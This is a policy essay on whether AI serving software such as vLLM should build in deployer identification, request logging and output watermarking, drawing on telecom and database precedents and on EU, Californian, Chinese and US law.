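
When vLLM's maintainers made request logging optional, they replaced the setting "disable_log_requests" with "enable_log_requests". They marked the old name as deprecated to warn other programmers that it would be removed. When they removed it, some programs that still used it stopped working.

Scale AI's llm-engine, which runs models on clusters, had a "sensitive log mode" in its production configuration that kept customers' prompts out of the logs by passing an option to vLLM. Newer versions of vLLM had renamed the option and didn't recognise the old name, so the servers crashed at start-up. lilyz-ai (2026) reported this on 11 March in pull request 779 on GitHub, which proposed translating the old name into the new one.

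NVIDIA's Dynamo, which spreads serving work over many machines, had the same problem. jdebache (2025) found in November that Dynamo crashed with the latest development version of vLLM, and expected it to crash with version 0.12 too. lilyz-ai dated the option's removal to version 0.17. Perhaps these versions differ because vLLM removed the option from its Python code before removing it from the command line.

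Eight days after the first report, lilyz-ai proposed a different fix in pull request 783, which would make llm-engine accept the old option but ignore it. An automated reviewer objected that a privacy setting could then stop working without anyone noticing. Ignoring the option is probably harmless as long as vLLM leaves request logging off by default. But if vLLM's maintainers turned it on by default to improve accountability, a deployer with this fix could start recording prompts it had meant to keep out of its logs.

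The maintainers changed only a switch for an existing function, and they announced the change in advance. A new identity check that every calling program had to pass would be much more disruptive.

### Why late changes cost more

As more people use a piece of software, a change to it can break more programs. If vLLM began to require a verified identity with each request, every program that calls it would need an update, including programs that nobody maintains any more. Optional fields avoid this because programs written before the fields existed still work without them. The current vLLM guide lists optional fields for a session ID, for a label showing which version of the weights produced each part of an answer, and for watermarking.

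Maintainers also have to find every route that a new check should cover. vLLM's key check once covered only routes beginning with /v1. The maintainers have since added three more prefixes, most recently /cohere, but some routes that need the check still lack it. A check that covered every route except a short list would have been easier to add when vLLM had only a few routes.

Old versions stay in use long after a fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-48746*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a way to get past vLLM's key check without a key. The flaw affected every version from 0.3.0, released in early 2024, until 0.22.0, and the entry appeared in June 2026. Red Hat listed seven of its products as affected, including one for automating server management, whose users may not know that it contains vLLM. The maintainers' fix protects those users only after Red Hat updates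 the product and they install the update. A new identification or logging function would have to reach users in the same way.

With enough money, maintainers can repair broken programs, find open routes and support old versions, but they can't recover records that were never made. OpenAI used stored records to find the Medicare intrusion weeks later, whereas a deployer who lost vLLM's request log in an upgrade can't recover the missing entries.

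### Wiretaps in US telephone networks

In October 1994, the US Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because digital telephone networks were making it harder for the police to tap calls. The act required telephone companies to build in a way to intercept a customer's calls under a court order. Congress authorised $500 million to modify equipment installed by 1 January 1995, while companies paid for newer equipment themselves. If the government didn't pay to modify an older switch, it counted as compliant until the company replaced it or made a major upgrade.

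The original deadline was October 1998, but the industry did not publish its technical standard until December 1997. The FBI wanted more functions than the standard included, and the dispute went to court. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, moved the main deadline to June 2000 and the deadline for the last disputed functions to June 2002. It later extended the act to broadband and internet telephone services, with a deadline in May 2007.

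The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the results in 2006, when the government had spent about $450 million. The FBI estimated that the interception software was active on 10 to 20% of landline equipment, about half of wireless equipment from before 1995, and 90% of newer wireless equipment. The wireless figures fit the view that building interception in works better than retrofitting it, although companies may also have had little interest in upgrading switches they were about to retire.

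Built-in interception also gave intruders something to exploit. In 2004 and 2005, somebody used the interception functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to tap about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024, US agencies said hackers linked to China had copied information about court-ordered surveillance from American telephone companies. A large store of AI prompts would be a similar target.

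The comparison between CALEA and serving software is weakest on enforcement. Telephone companies are licensed businesses that buy their switches from a few manufacturers, and the FCC can fine them. Someone who runs downloaded weights has no licence and can delete the logging function. CALEA also lets the police intercept one person's calls after a court order, whereas an audit log records everyone in advance.

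### Signed caller ID

Scammers can make a call appear to come from almost any number. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of linked standards, addresses this with signatures similar to those on web requests from AI agents. The caller's telephone company signs the call with a certified key, and the receiving company verifies the signature. The signing company also states whether it knows both who the customer is and that they have the right to use the number, only who the customer is, or only where the call entered its network.

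The IETF began work on standards for signed caller ID in 2013 and published the main ones in February 2018. Congress passed a law requiring signed caller ID in December 2019, and the FCC required large phone companies to comply by 30 June 2021. The FCC gave small companies up to two more years because of the cost. The law banned a separate charge on consumers' bills, so companies absorbed the expense into their general costs, and the total is hard to estimate. The FCC estimated that eliminating illegal scam calls would be worth more than $3 billion a year.

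That benefit has mostly not occurred. YouMail, a company that blocks unwanted calls, estimated that Americans received about 50 billion automated calls in 2021 and 53 billion in 2024, though these include legal calls such as appointment reminders. Older equipment can't carry the signature, so a call that passes through it arrives unsigned. Many scam calls now have valid signatures because a telephone company can sign for a dishonest customer. The signatures do help investigators find the company that let a call onto the network.

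The comparison with telephone calls fits signed web requests better than it fits text. Telephone companies must refuse calls directly from a company missing from an FCC register, and a website could refuse unsigned agents in the same way. But nobody can refuse every unsigned paragraph that a person pastes into an e-mail.

### Safer defaults in databases

MongoDB and Elasticsearch, two widely used database programs, became more secure by default without any law requiring it. MongoDB's default settings once allowed connections from any machine without a password. In 2014 its maintainers changed the default in some installation packages to accept only connections from the same machine, and in late 2017 they extended the change to all packages. Elasticsearch adopted the same default in 2015. Its maker, Elastic, charged for password protection until May 2019 and turned it on by default in February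 2022.

The changes to MongoDB and Elasticsearch probably took little programming, but neither company has clearly stated what they cost. Deployers also had to do some of the work. After MongoDB's change, a program on another machine could not connect to a new installation until someone changed a setting. After Elasticsearch's change, programs needed a password and an encrypted connection.

The harm from waiting was more visible. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 open MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms. In July 2020, more than two years after the last of MongoDB's packages began accepting only local connections by default, another attacker left ransom notes on 22,900 databases, about 47% of the MongoDB databases reachable online. Their owners had either kept an old version or opened the database to the network themselves. Ollama has also accepted only local connections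 by default, but tens of thousands of Ollama servers are still open.

Nobody knows how many databases would have been open without the new defaults. Deployers also have less reason to leave identification on than to keep a password, because a password protects their own data, while a verified name on each output mainly helps outsiders. The database example is therefore a better guide to requiring a key from callers than to identifying deployers.

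### Calculating whether to build now

CALEA's deadlines slipped by almost four years, partly because the law came before the technical standard. Large companies had to adopt signed caller ID within only 18 months of the law requiring it, but the main standards already existed. Waiting for a standard can therefore save money, even though it makes the retrofit larger.

A simple rule is to build now if

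C < p × ( R / (1 + r)^t + H )

Here *C* is the cost of building the function now and running it for *t* years, and *p* is the probability that people will need it by then. *R* is the cost of a retrofit in year *t*, and *r* is the discount rate, which converts future costs into today's money. *H* is the harm before year *t* that the function would have prevented, also in today's money. Running costs after year *t* are the same either way, so the rule leaves them out.

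The following numbers are invented. Suppose that building a function now and running it for five years costs $2 million, and that there is a 40% chance it will be needed. If it is needed but wasn't built, retrofitting it in five years would cost $8 million, and its absence until then would cause $1 million in harm. At a 5% discount rate, the retrofit would cost $6.27 million in today's money, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × (6.27 + 1), or $2.91 million. Building now is therefore cheaper. Waiting would be cheaper if the probability of need were below about 28%.

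This calculation assumes that the function built today is the one people will need. If there is instead a 50% chance that the eventual standard will differ, and converting to it would cost $5 million in five years, or $3.92 million today, then building now has an extra expected cost of 0.4 × 0.5 × 3.92, or $0.78 million. The total of $2.78 million is barely below the cost of waiting, and waiting becomes cheaper if the chance of a different standard exceeds 58%.

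Maintainers can also prepare to add a function later without building it now. They could send every request through a single checkpoint and reserve optional fields for an identity. Suppose this preparation costs $0.2 million and halves the cost of the retrofit to $4 million.

| Choice (invented figures, $ million) | Cost now | Expected later cost and harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2.91 | 2.91 |
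| Build the whole function | 2.00 | 0.78 | 2.78 |
| Prepare a checkpoint and optional fields | 0.20 | 1.65 | 1.85 |

Preparation is the cheapest choice here, and would still be if it reduced the retrofit cost by only 13%. The result depends more on the amount of harm in the meantime. If that were $6 million instead of $1 million, building everything would be cheapest, with a total of $2.78 million, compared with $3.85 million for preparing and $4.91 million for waiting.

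Request logs and watermarks differ on these points. There is a strong case for building in request logging early, because missing records can't be recovered, while a deployer can usually convert old entries to a new format. There is a better case for waiting on watermarks that carry a deployer's number, because the methods improved so much between 2025 and 2026 that anyone who had built in an older one would already want to replace it.

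The rule also adds together costs that fall on different people. Maintainers pay for the engineering, and deployers pay to run the function and update their programs. Much of the harm falls on third parties, such as people who receive fraudulent e-mails. A maintainer who counts only the project's own costs will therefore tend to wait, even when building the function now would cost less overall.

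## What current law requires

A law can make it expensive for companies to leave identification, logging or marking out of their products. The EU, California and China all require some of these functions, and the US government has proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers. These rules bind companies that offer AI products and some of the platforms that distribute models or content. None is addressed to the maintainers of serving software.

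### Event logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, or if it is part of a regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device. An ordinary chatbot or e-mail assistant is usually not high-risk.

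The Act requires the system to be able to record events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that companies need to monitor it in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It doesn't prescribe a format, and a log could meet this standard without most of the fields an investigator would want, such as a hash of the weights or a pseudonym for the user.

The law specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the staff who verified the result, who are the only people the logs must name.

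*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to decide or check something. This is a fair point about what investigators need, but Article 12 doesn't seem to set such a strict requirement, since it largely lets the provider choose which events to log.

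Article 12 requires only that the system be able to log. Unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise, Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system (the Act's "deployer"). For example, a bank that runs a vendor's credit-scoring system on its own servers will probably hold the logs itself, but the vendor probably will if it hosts the system.

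None of these logging duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Systems on the market by the relevant date generally become subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly after it, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required logging if its design doesn't change significantly.

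### Marks and disclosures under Article 50

Article 50(2) covers many more systems. Anyone who provides a system that generates audio, images, video or text must ensure that its outputs have a machine-readable mark and can be detected as AI-generated. The mark has to show that the output is artificial, but the Act doesn't require it to identify the company that made the output or the user.

The duty began on 2 August 2026. Systems placed on the market before that date have until 2 December 2026 to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Providers don't have to mark outputs produced before August. The law also exempts tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input, and systems legally authorised for fighting crime.

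Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. This duty had no transition period. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) add something close to identification. For example, an AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and "the person on whose behalf" it is acting.

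The legal basis for that addition is weak. Article 50(1) mentions only the first disclosure, and the guidelines are not binding, so a company could dispute the second in court. The person behind an agent may also not be the company that runs the model. The duty covers contact with people, but the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was dealing with a website, so it probably would not have had to name anyone even if the portal had been in Europe.

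The European Commission approved the text on 20 July. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) stated that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations were ready. Formal adoption seems to have happened since. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

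The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. The Act sets the same limits for breaches of the logging duties.

### The code of practice on marking

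Companies can use a voluntary code to show that their marks comply. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on images, audio, video and text in a file format that supports metadata. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

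The code lets providers restrict the text detector to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and the police, because watermarks in text may be unreliable.

Most companies will probably use C2PA manifests for the metadata. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the code's criteria. Signatories also have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, so that fact-checkers no longer have to try each provider's detector in turn.

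The code encourages, but does not require, providers to put their own name, the system's name and a timestamp in the metadata. They may also add the model's version. A start-up that provides a product built on somebody else's model would put its own name there, but an organisation that only uses the product would not be named.

Logging is optional too, and the code limits it in ways that would hinder an investigator. A provider that logs content to recognise it later may log only the outputs, and must let users control what it logs and how long it keeps it. Bontcheva and colleagues add that the measure creates no general commitment to keep prompts. A fraudster could presumably use their control over the log to exclude their own outputs, though the provider could still keep a separate security log where data protection law allows it.

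The European Commission has confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance, and says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. A provider that doesn't sign has to prove that its own measures work. The guidelines suggest comparing them with the code's measures, and warn that the provider may receive more requests for information.

### Open-source software and self-hosted servers in the EU

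The AI Act exempts most free and open-source AI systems, but the exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems or any system subject to Article 50. An open-source image generator must therefore mark its pictures as AI-generated, just as a commercial one must.

Under the guidelines, Article 50 does not apply to open-source components (software, models and tools that developers build into an AI system) unless they are AI systems themselves. vLLM fits the description of a component well, because it can't generate anything without model weights. Ollama's desktop application is harder to classify, because it fetches a model and opens a chat window for the user. The Commission only encourages component maintainers to include marking functions where this is proportionate and feasible.

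Article 50 also does not cover weights that a developer publishes without a system around them. The European Commission encourages developers to build marking into the model anyway, because this would help the companies that later use the model. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, marking may form part of the safety measures that other provisions already require.

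The duty to mark outputs falls on whoever combines the software with the weights. Under the guidelines, a company that builds a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if only its own staff use it. A firm that runs Llama in vLLM for its employees would probably have to mark the outputs itself, which means installing an add-on such as *vllm-sbw*.

The Act's exemption for personal use covers only deployers, so a hobbyist who combines vLLM and Llama at home could appear to be a provider with a duty to mark output. The hobbyist probably isn't one, because the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a system on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, which few people do at home.

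The code is less strict about software that people run themselves. Signatories must keep their private signing keys secret except where the setting makes this impossible, such as in local deployment. Most signatories must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, but open-source providers only have to tell users in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice.

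### California's hidden disclosures

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is more specific than EU law about what a mark must contain. The state passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. It applies to anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users.

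Such a provider must put a hidden ("latent") disclosure in the images, video and audio that its system creates or alters. To the extent that this is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must contain, or link to a permanent web page with:

- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the system
- the time and date of creation or alteration
- a unique identifier.

The disclosure must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The provider must give the public a free tool that reads the disclosure and offer users the option of a visible label.

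California's act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help with a fraudulent e-mail. An investigator could use the unique identifier in a fraudulent picture to find the provider's record of the session, but only if the provider chose to keep one, which the act doesn't require. The act requires attribution to the company behind the system, but to protect users, the public tool must leave out any data that could identify a particular user.

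Under the act, a provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to keep the system capable of adding the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This rule meaningfully constrains a company with a handful of commercial licensees, but it is hard to apply to open models because the copyright grant in Apache 2.0, one of the most common open-source licences, is irrevocable. It is also unclear when a developer that publishes only weights would reach the act's threshold for monthly users, since it may have no users of its own.

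From 1 January 2027, AB 853 requires social networks, file-sharing and mass messaging services, and search engines with more than two million monthly users to check content for provenance data and show users what they find. It also bars them from knowingly removing that data. From 2028, camera makers will have duties to embed provenance data.

The duty on sites that host models matters more for self-hosting. A website that offers the source code or weights of a generative AI system for download to Californians, such as Hugging Face, may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. The effect of this duty depends largely on what counts as the system. The program around an image model often marks the output, as with Stable Diffusion, and the weights alone do not. A strict reading could therefore force Hugging Face to remove many image models. A lenient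 reading would let weights stay up as long as some program that marks their output exists, which would achieve very little.

The same duty comes closer than anything else in these laws to covering serving software. A site like GitHub, where developers publish source code, might have to treat an image-generation program as the source code of a generative AI system. The duty is less likely to apply to vLLM's own code, because that code contains no model and the required disclosures don't cover text. The word "knowingly" also protects a site that hosts millions of files and has checked few of them.

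The penalty for a provider or platform is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider that ignored one requirement for a year would owe about $1.8 million if a court counted one violation a day, which is a small sum for a company with millions of users. The state's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue. If a licensee keeps using a system after losing its licence, they can get only an injunction and their legal costs.

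### China's labels, logs and real names

China's labelling rules are the broadest of the three. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September 2025 along with a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025.

AI services must generally add two labels. One is visible or audible to the user, such as a line at the start of a text. The other is in the file's metadata and must identify the content as AI-generated and include the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The technical standard gives these fields names such as "ContentProducer" and "ProduceID". The rules encourage a watermark but don't require one, so the provider's name can be removed as easily as a C2PA manifest.

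Platforms that distribute content must look for the metadata and warn users when they find it. If a platform finds no metadata but detects signs of AI generation, it must label the content as suspected AI output. The platform also adds its own name or code and reference number. An investigator who obtains the file could therefore learn which service made it and which platform distributed it.

A provider may deliver content without the visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a log for at least six months that includes information about who received the content. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so. That ban would cover a program written to strip labels, but probably not ordinary serving software that never added a label.

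China's 2023 regulation on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text and media, requires services to verify their users' real identities, for example through a mobile number or identity card, and to keep logs. The country's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Services that can influence public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the authorities, so the government knows who runs them.

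Together, these rules require a public AI service in China to identify itself, identify its users, keep logs and mark its output. The main gap is private use. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use it without offering it to the public in mainland China, and the labelling duties apply to service providers, so a company's internal server and a hobbyist's computer are largely outside these rules. The deep synthesis regulation also covers "technical supporters", which could conceivably include the maintainers of serving software, but it places the duties to label and log on service providers. The labelling rules set no fines of their own, so regulators have to rely on penalties in other laws.

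### The US cloud proposal and the bills on remote access

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have affected deployers who rent their machines. US cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who own the account. They would also have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or the customer last used it.

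The proposal would have applied to someone abroad who rented a GPU to run vLLM, but not to an American who did the same. A second part would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Cloud companies would not have had to report customers for running a finished model, or record what anyone asked it.

The comment period closed in April 2024. The department had issued no final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. That revocation did not cover the January 2021 order behind the identity checks, so the department could in principle still finish the rule, but there is no sign that it has.

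Congress has worked on a related problem. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company can sometimes rent the same chips through a cloud service. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Department of Commerce require a licence for such rentals. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed when the Senate didn't act, and a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The new version doesn't appear to have become law, and it will also lapse if the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

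Cloud companies would probably check customers' identities under the bill, even though it would not directly require this, because they would need to work out which customers need a licence. The checks would still leave out American customers and anyone renting chips that are not advanced enough to be on the control list.

### The fraudulent e-mail under each law

Suppose the company in the fraudulent e-mail example runs Llama in vLLM on its own machines, and the e-mail was 150 tokens long. In the EU, the code doesn't require a watermark in a text this short, and the company needs no event log because an e-mail agent is not normally high-risk. The agent should disclose whom it represents, if that part of the guidelines holds up in court. California law requires nothing because the output is text. In China, the company would have to verify users, keep logs and label the text if it offered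 the agent to the public, but most of these duties would not apply to an internal agent. A US federal rule of the kind proposed would not apply because the company rents no machines.

None of these laws generally requires serving software to include all three functions. China's rules come closest in substance, but they apply to services offered to the public, which must find software that lets them comply. The laws still give maintainers an indirect reason to provide hooks, because a company that must mark or log its outputs will prefer serving software that makes this easy. In the EU, that reason is already fairly strong for marking, weaker for logging until December 2027, and almost absent for identification.

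| Law or proposal | Party bound | Identification | Logging | Attribution | Serving software regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Only staff who verify biometric matches | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No | Only as part of a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) and (2) | Providers of interactive and generative systems | Agents should name whom they represent, under non-binding guidelines | No | Yes, as AI-generated, without a name | No; open-source components are exempt |
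| California, SB 942 and AB 853 | Providers with over a million monthly users; large platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027 | Provider's name in the mark; users protected | No | Yes, for images, video and audio | Not directly, but hosting sites may not knowingly offer systems that don't mark their output |
| China, labelling and earlier rules | Public AI services and content platforms | Provider's name or code in metadata; users' real identities | Yes, with six-month minimums for some logs | Yes | No, apart from tools for removing labels |
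| US cloud proposal, 2024 | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign customers only | Customer records, not use of the model | No | No; apparently never made final |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Companies that rent controlled chips to foreign customers | Indirectly, through licences | No | No | No; passed only by the House |

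## Mandatory, default-on or optional

No government seems to have proposed a law that would make all serving software identify its deployer, log requests and mark outputs. The case for such a law draws on arguments for narrower rules, such as Egan and Heim's proposed customer checks at cloud companies. It has four premises:

1. Investigators need to be able to identify deployers.
2. Deployers bear only part of the cost of harm that nobody can trace to them.
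3. Too few deployers will adopt these functions voluntarily.
4. Adding the functions later will cost more.

All four are at least partly true. They still don't justify a mandate for everyone, mainly because the deployers who cause the most harm are probably the least likely to comply.

### Do investigators need the deployer's name?

An investigator who has only a network address can still ask the hosting company or internet provider for the customer's name. An ID might save time, but Chan and colleagues note that the police might still need a warrant for the deployers' logs.

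An ID is more useful when an agent moves between services. A website can cancel a malfunctioning agent's API key and block its network address, but the agent can still cause the same trouble at other websites. A shared ID would let every affected website report the agent to its deployer.

If someone hijacked the server, the deployer's name identifies only a victim. The investigator then needs to know who sent the requests, which a key check and a log might reveal. For open servers, those two functions are more useful than deployer identification.

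### Who bears the cost of untraceable harm?

Most of the harm from a fraudulent e-mail falls on the person who receives it. Courts can often make a wrongdoer pay, but a victim can't sue a deployer whom nobody has identified, so untraceable deployers have less reason to be careful. This limit on ordinary liability is the best argument for some kind of government action.

A rule requiring deployer identification, logging and output attribution should not necessarily cover every deployer. Let *c* be the yearly cost of these functions to a deployer, *b* the deployer's own benefit, and *h* the harm to other people that the functions prevent. A self-interested deployer adopts them if *b* > *c*, but society gains if *b* + *h* > *c*.

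Suppose there are 100,000 deployers, with *c* at $100, *b* at $30 and *h* averaging $50. Nobody adopts the functions voluntarily, and a universal mandate would lose money:

100,000 × (30 + 50 − 100) = −$2 million a year

Now suppose that 1,000 of these deployers cause all the harm, so that *h* is $5,000 for each of them and zero for the rest. A rule that covered only those 1,000 would be well worth having:

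1,000 × (30 + 5,000 − 100) = $4.93 million a year

These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured *h*. The second result also assumes that the government can tell in advance which deployers are risky, and that those deployers don't remove the functions.

### Is voluntary adoption too low?

There seem to be no published figures on how many vLLM or Ollama deployers turn on API keys or request logs. The exposed Ollama servers suggest that many don't, but the scans that find them miss servers behind a firewall.

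Chan and colleagues mention HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, as a standard that became normal without central enforcement. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates in late 2015, and browsers increasingly warned people about websites without one. The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from about 40% to over 80% in five years.

Website owners adopted HTTPS partly because they would otherwise lose visitors. They could similarly pressure operators of AI agents to sign their requests by slowing down unsigned ones. Nobody outside a company has that kind of leverage over its private logs, so voluntary adoption is more likely to stay low for logging than for signed requests.

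Late adoption is also costlier for logs than for deployer watermarks, since nobody can recover missing records.

### Would harmful deployers comply?

A mandate could require maintainers to include the functions or require deployers to use them. If maintainers had to include them, careless deployers would get them automatically, but a fraudster could run an altered version. If deployers had to use them, those who didn't would risk a penalty, which would matter to a bank but not to somebody the authorities can't find.

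A supporter could fairly reply that a mandate need not stop every offender, since number plates are useful even though some criminals steal them. But a general mandate would be much harder to enforce than a number-plate law, because a police officer can see that a car has no plate, whereas a server without a log looks the same from outside as a server with one.

### How often people change defaults

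People often leave default settings alone, and a default-on function needs no enforcement when they do. Spool (2011, *Do users change their settings?*) collected Microsoft Word settings files from several hundred people and found that fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Autosave was off by default, so nearly everyone was working without it. Several people said that Microsoft must know what it was doing, but a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as placeholders for defaults that nobody later gave him.

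However, people who install vLLM are not typical Word users. The programmers and designers in Spool's sample almost always changed some of their settings, and often changed more than 40%.

*Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 392 people, about 42% of whom had studied or worked in information technology. It estimates that 91% of the participants' routers ran on default settings, though many participants had changed the default password. The 91% figure is rough because the researchers distributed the survey through their own contacts and relied on self-reports.

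People are more likely to change a setting when they care about the result. *Writing for the 98%* (Monica at Mozilla, 2013) cites a Pew survey in which 71% of people under 30 and 55% of those over 50 said they had changed their settings on social networks.

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has tested defaults in randomised trials, which are better evidence than surveys. Its *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes a trial in which adults used a mock video site and could choose to reduce the sensitive content they saw.

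| Option the site selected in advance | Adults who ended up with less sensitive content |
|---|---|
| All content | 15% |
| Neither | 24% |
| Less sensitive content | 42% |

Making the protective setting the default nearly tripled the share of adults who ended up with it, compared with the opposite default, but most adults switched away from it. In a newer trial, children and adults mostly kept safer defaults for location sharing and direct messages. Ofcom warns that mock sites can't fully reproduce the influence of friends and social norms.

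Microsoft and Google both report good results from turning on security protections by default. In October 2019, Microsoft did this for new business customers, with protections that included multifactor authentication (requiring a second proof of identity besides the password). It later reported that the more than 30 million organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer compromises than its customers overall, and that most left the defaults on. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports that the company turned on a similar second step for over 150 million people and saw a 50% drop in compromised accounts.

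Neither figure comes from a controlled trial. Organisations that kept Microsoft's defaults may differ from the rest in size or in how attractive they are to attackers. Both measures, like database passwords, protect the people who leave them on, so the results support a default key much better than a default watermark.

### Defaults in government guidance and law

Cybersecurity agencies in 13 countries, including the US, Germany and Japan, have jointly advised software makers to use the safest settings by default. They want products to log security events by default, at no extra charge, because many customers don't realise how valuable logs are until after an incident. They also recommend repeated warnings, like a car's seat belt chime, when a product is in an unsafe state. Ollama could follow this advice by printing a warning every time it starts with outside connections allowed and no key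 required.

The advice is about logs that the customer keeps. It gives no support to a default that sends prompts to a central body.

From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software and connected devices sold in the EU to have secure default settings and, where their risks call for it, to record relevant internal activity unless the user opts out. The law could cover commercial serving packages such as NVIDIA's NIM, though it would not require them to log every prompt. Sellers would have to include a logging function that is on by default for deployers, which seems a sensible compromise for local logs.

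A company can also tighten a default gradually. Microsoft used to give people 14 days before they had to register for multifactor authentication, then removed that grace period. Maintainers of serving software could begin with a warning and require a key in a later version, to give deployers time to update their programs.

People who leave a default on haven't necessarily agreed to it. Spool's participants trusted a setting that nobody had chosen. This matters little for a random key, but a default that sent conversations to an outsider would collect them from many people who had never thought about it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent to cookies.

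### Anonymous speech and surveillance

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, has long defended anonymous speech and opposed extending CALEA, the US wiretap law for telephone networks, to internet services. American law gives anonymous writers considerable protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets after the state fined a woman for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax.

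A watermark with a deployer's number would in effect sign everything a person writes with a model at home. Many colour laser printers already do something similar by printing tiny yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the EFF decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they recorded the date, the time and the printer's serial number.

In 2017, a leaked US intelligence report appeared online with its printer tracking dots still visible. The FBI said it found the source, Reality Winner, through her employer's records. Six people had printed the report, and only Winner had e-mailed the news site from her work computer. The dots could have supported the case, but these local records were enough to identify her.

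Supporters of deployer watermarks can answer that only an investigator with the key could read the number, perhaps after a court order. This restriction protects people only where courts are independent and the key stays secret. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could force deployers to reveal who used a particular system, and that thieves could steal the database linking IDs to user accounts.

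South Korea's experience shows the risks of mandatory identification. From 2007, the country required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted, and by 2009 the rule covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. YouTube turned off uploads and comments on its Korean site instead of complying. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two services, Nate and Cyworld. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear fall in illegal posts and noting that users had moved to foreign sites.

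South Korea's rule identified people who posted online, whereas deployer identification would identify whoever runs a model. A hobbyist who runs a model for personal use would be identified as its user too, but identifying a company would not identify its thousands of customers. The privacy objection is therefore much stronger for home users than for businesses.

### Small projects and usage reports

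Open-source developers have objected to rules that treat free code like a commercial product. In 2023, the Python Software Foundation warned that an early draft of the Cyber Resilience Act could make it liable for code it gives away. The final law exempts free software that its makers don't sell or otherwise profit from, and sets lighter duties for foundations that support such software. Also in 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub and others asked the EU not to apply the AI Act's duties to people who only publish open-source components.

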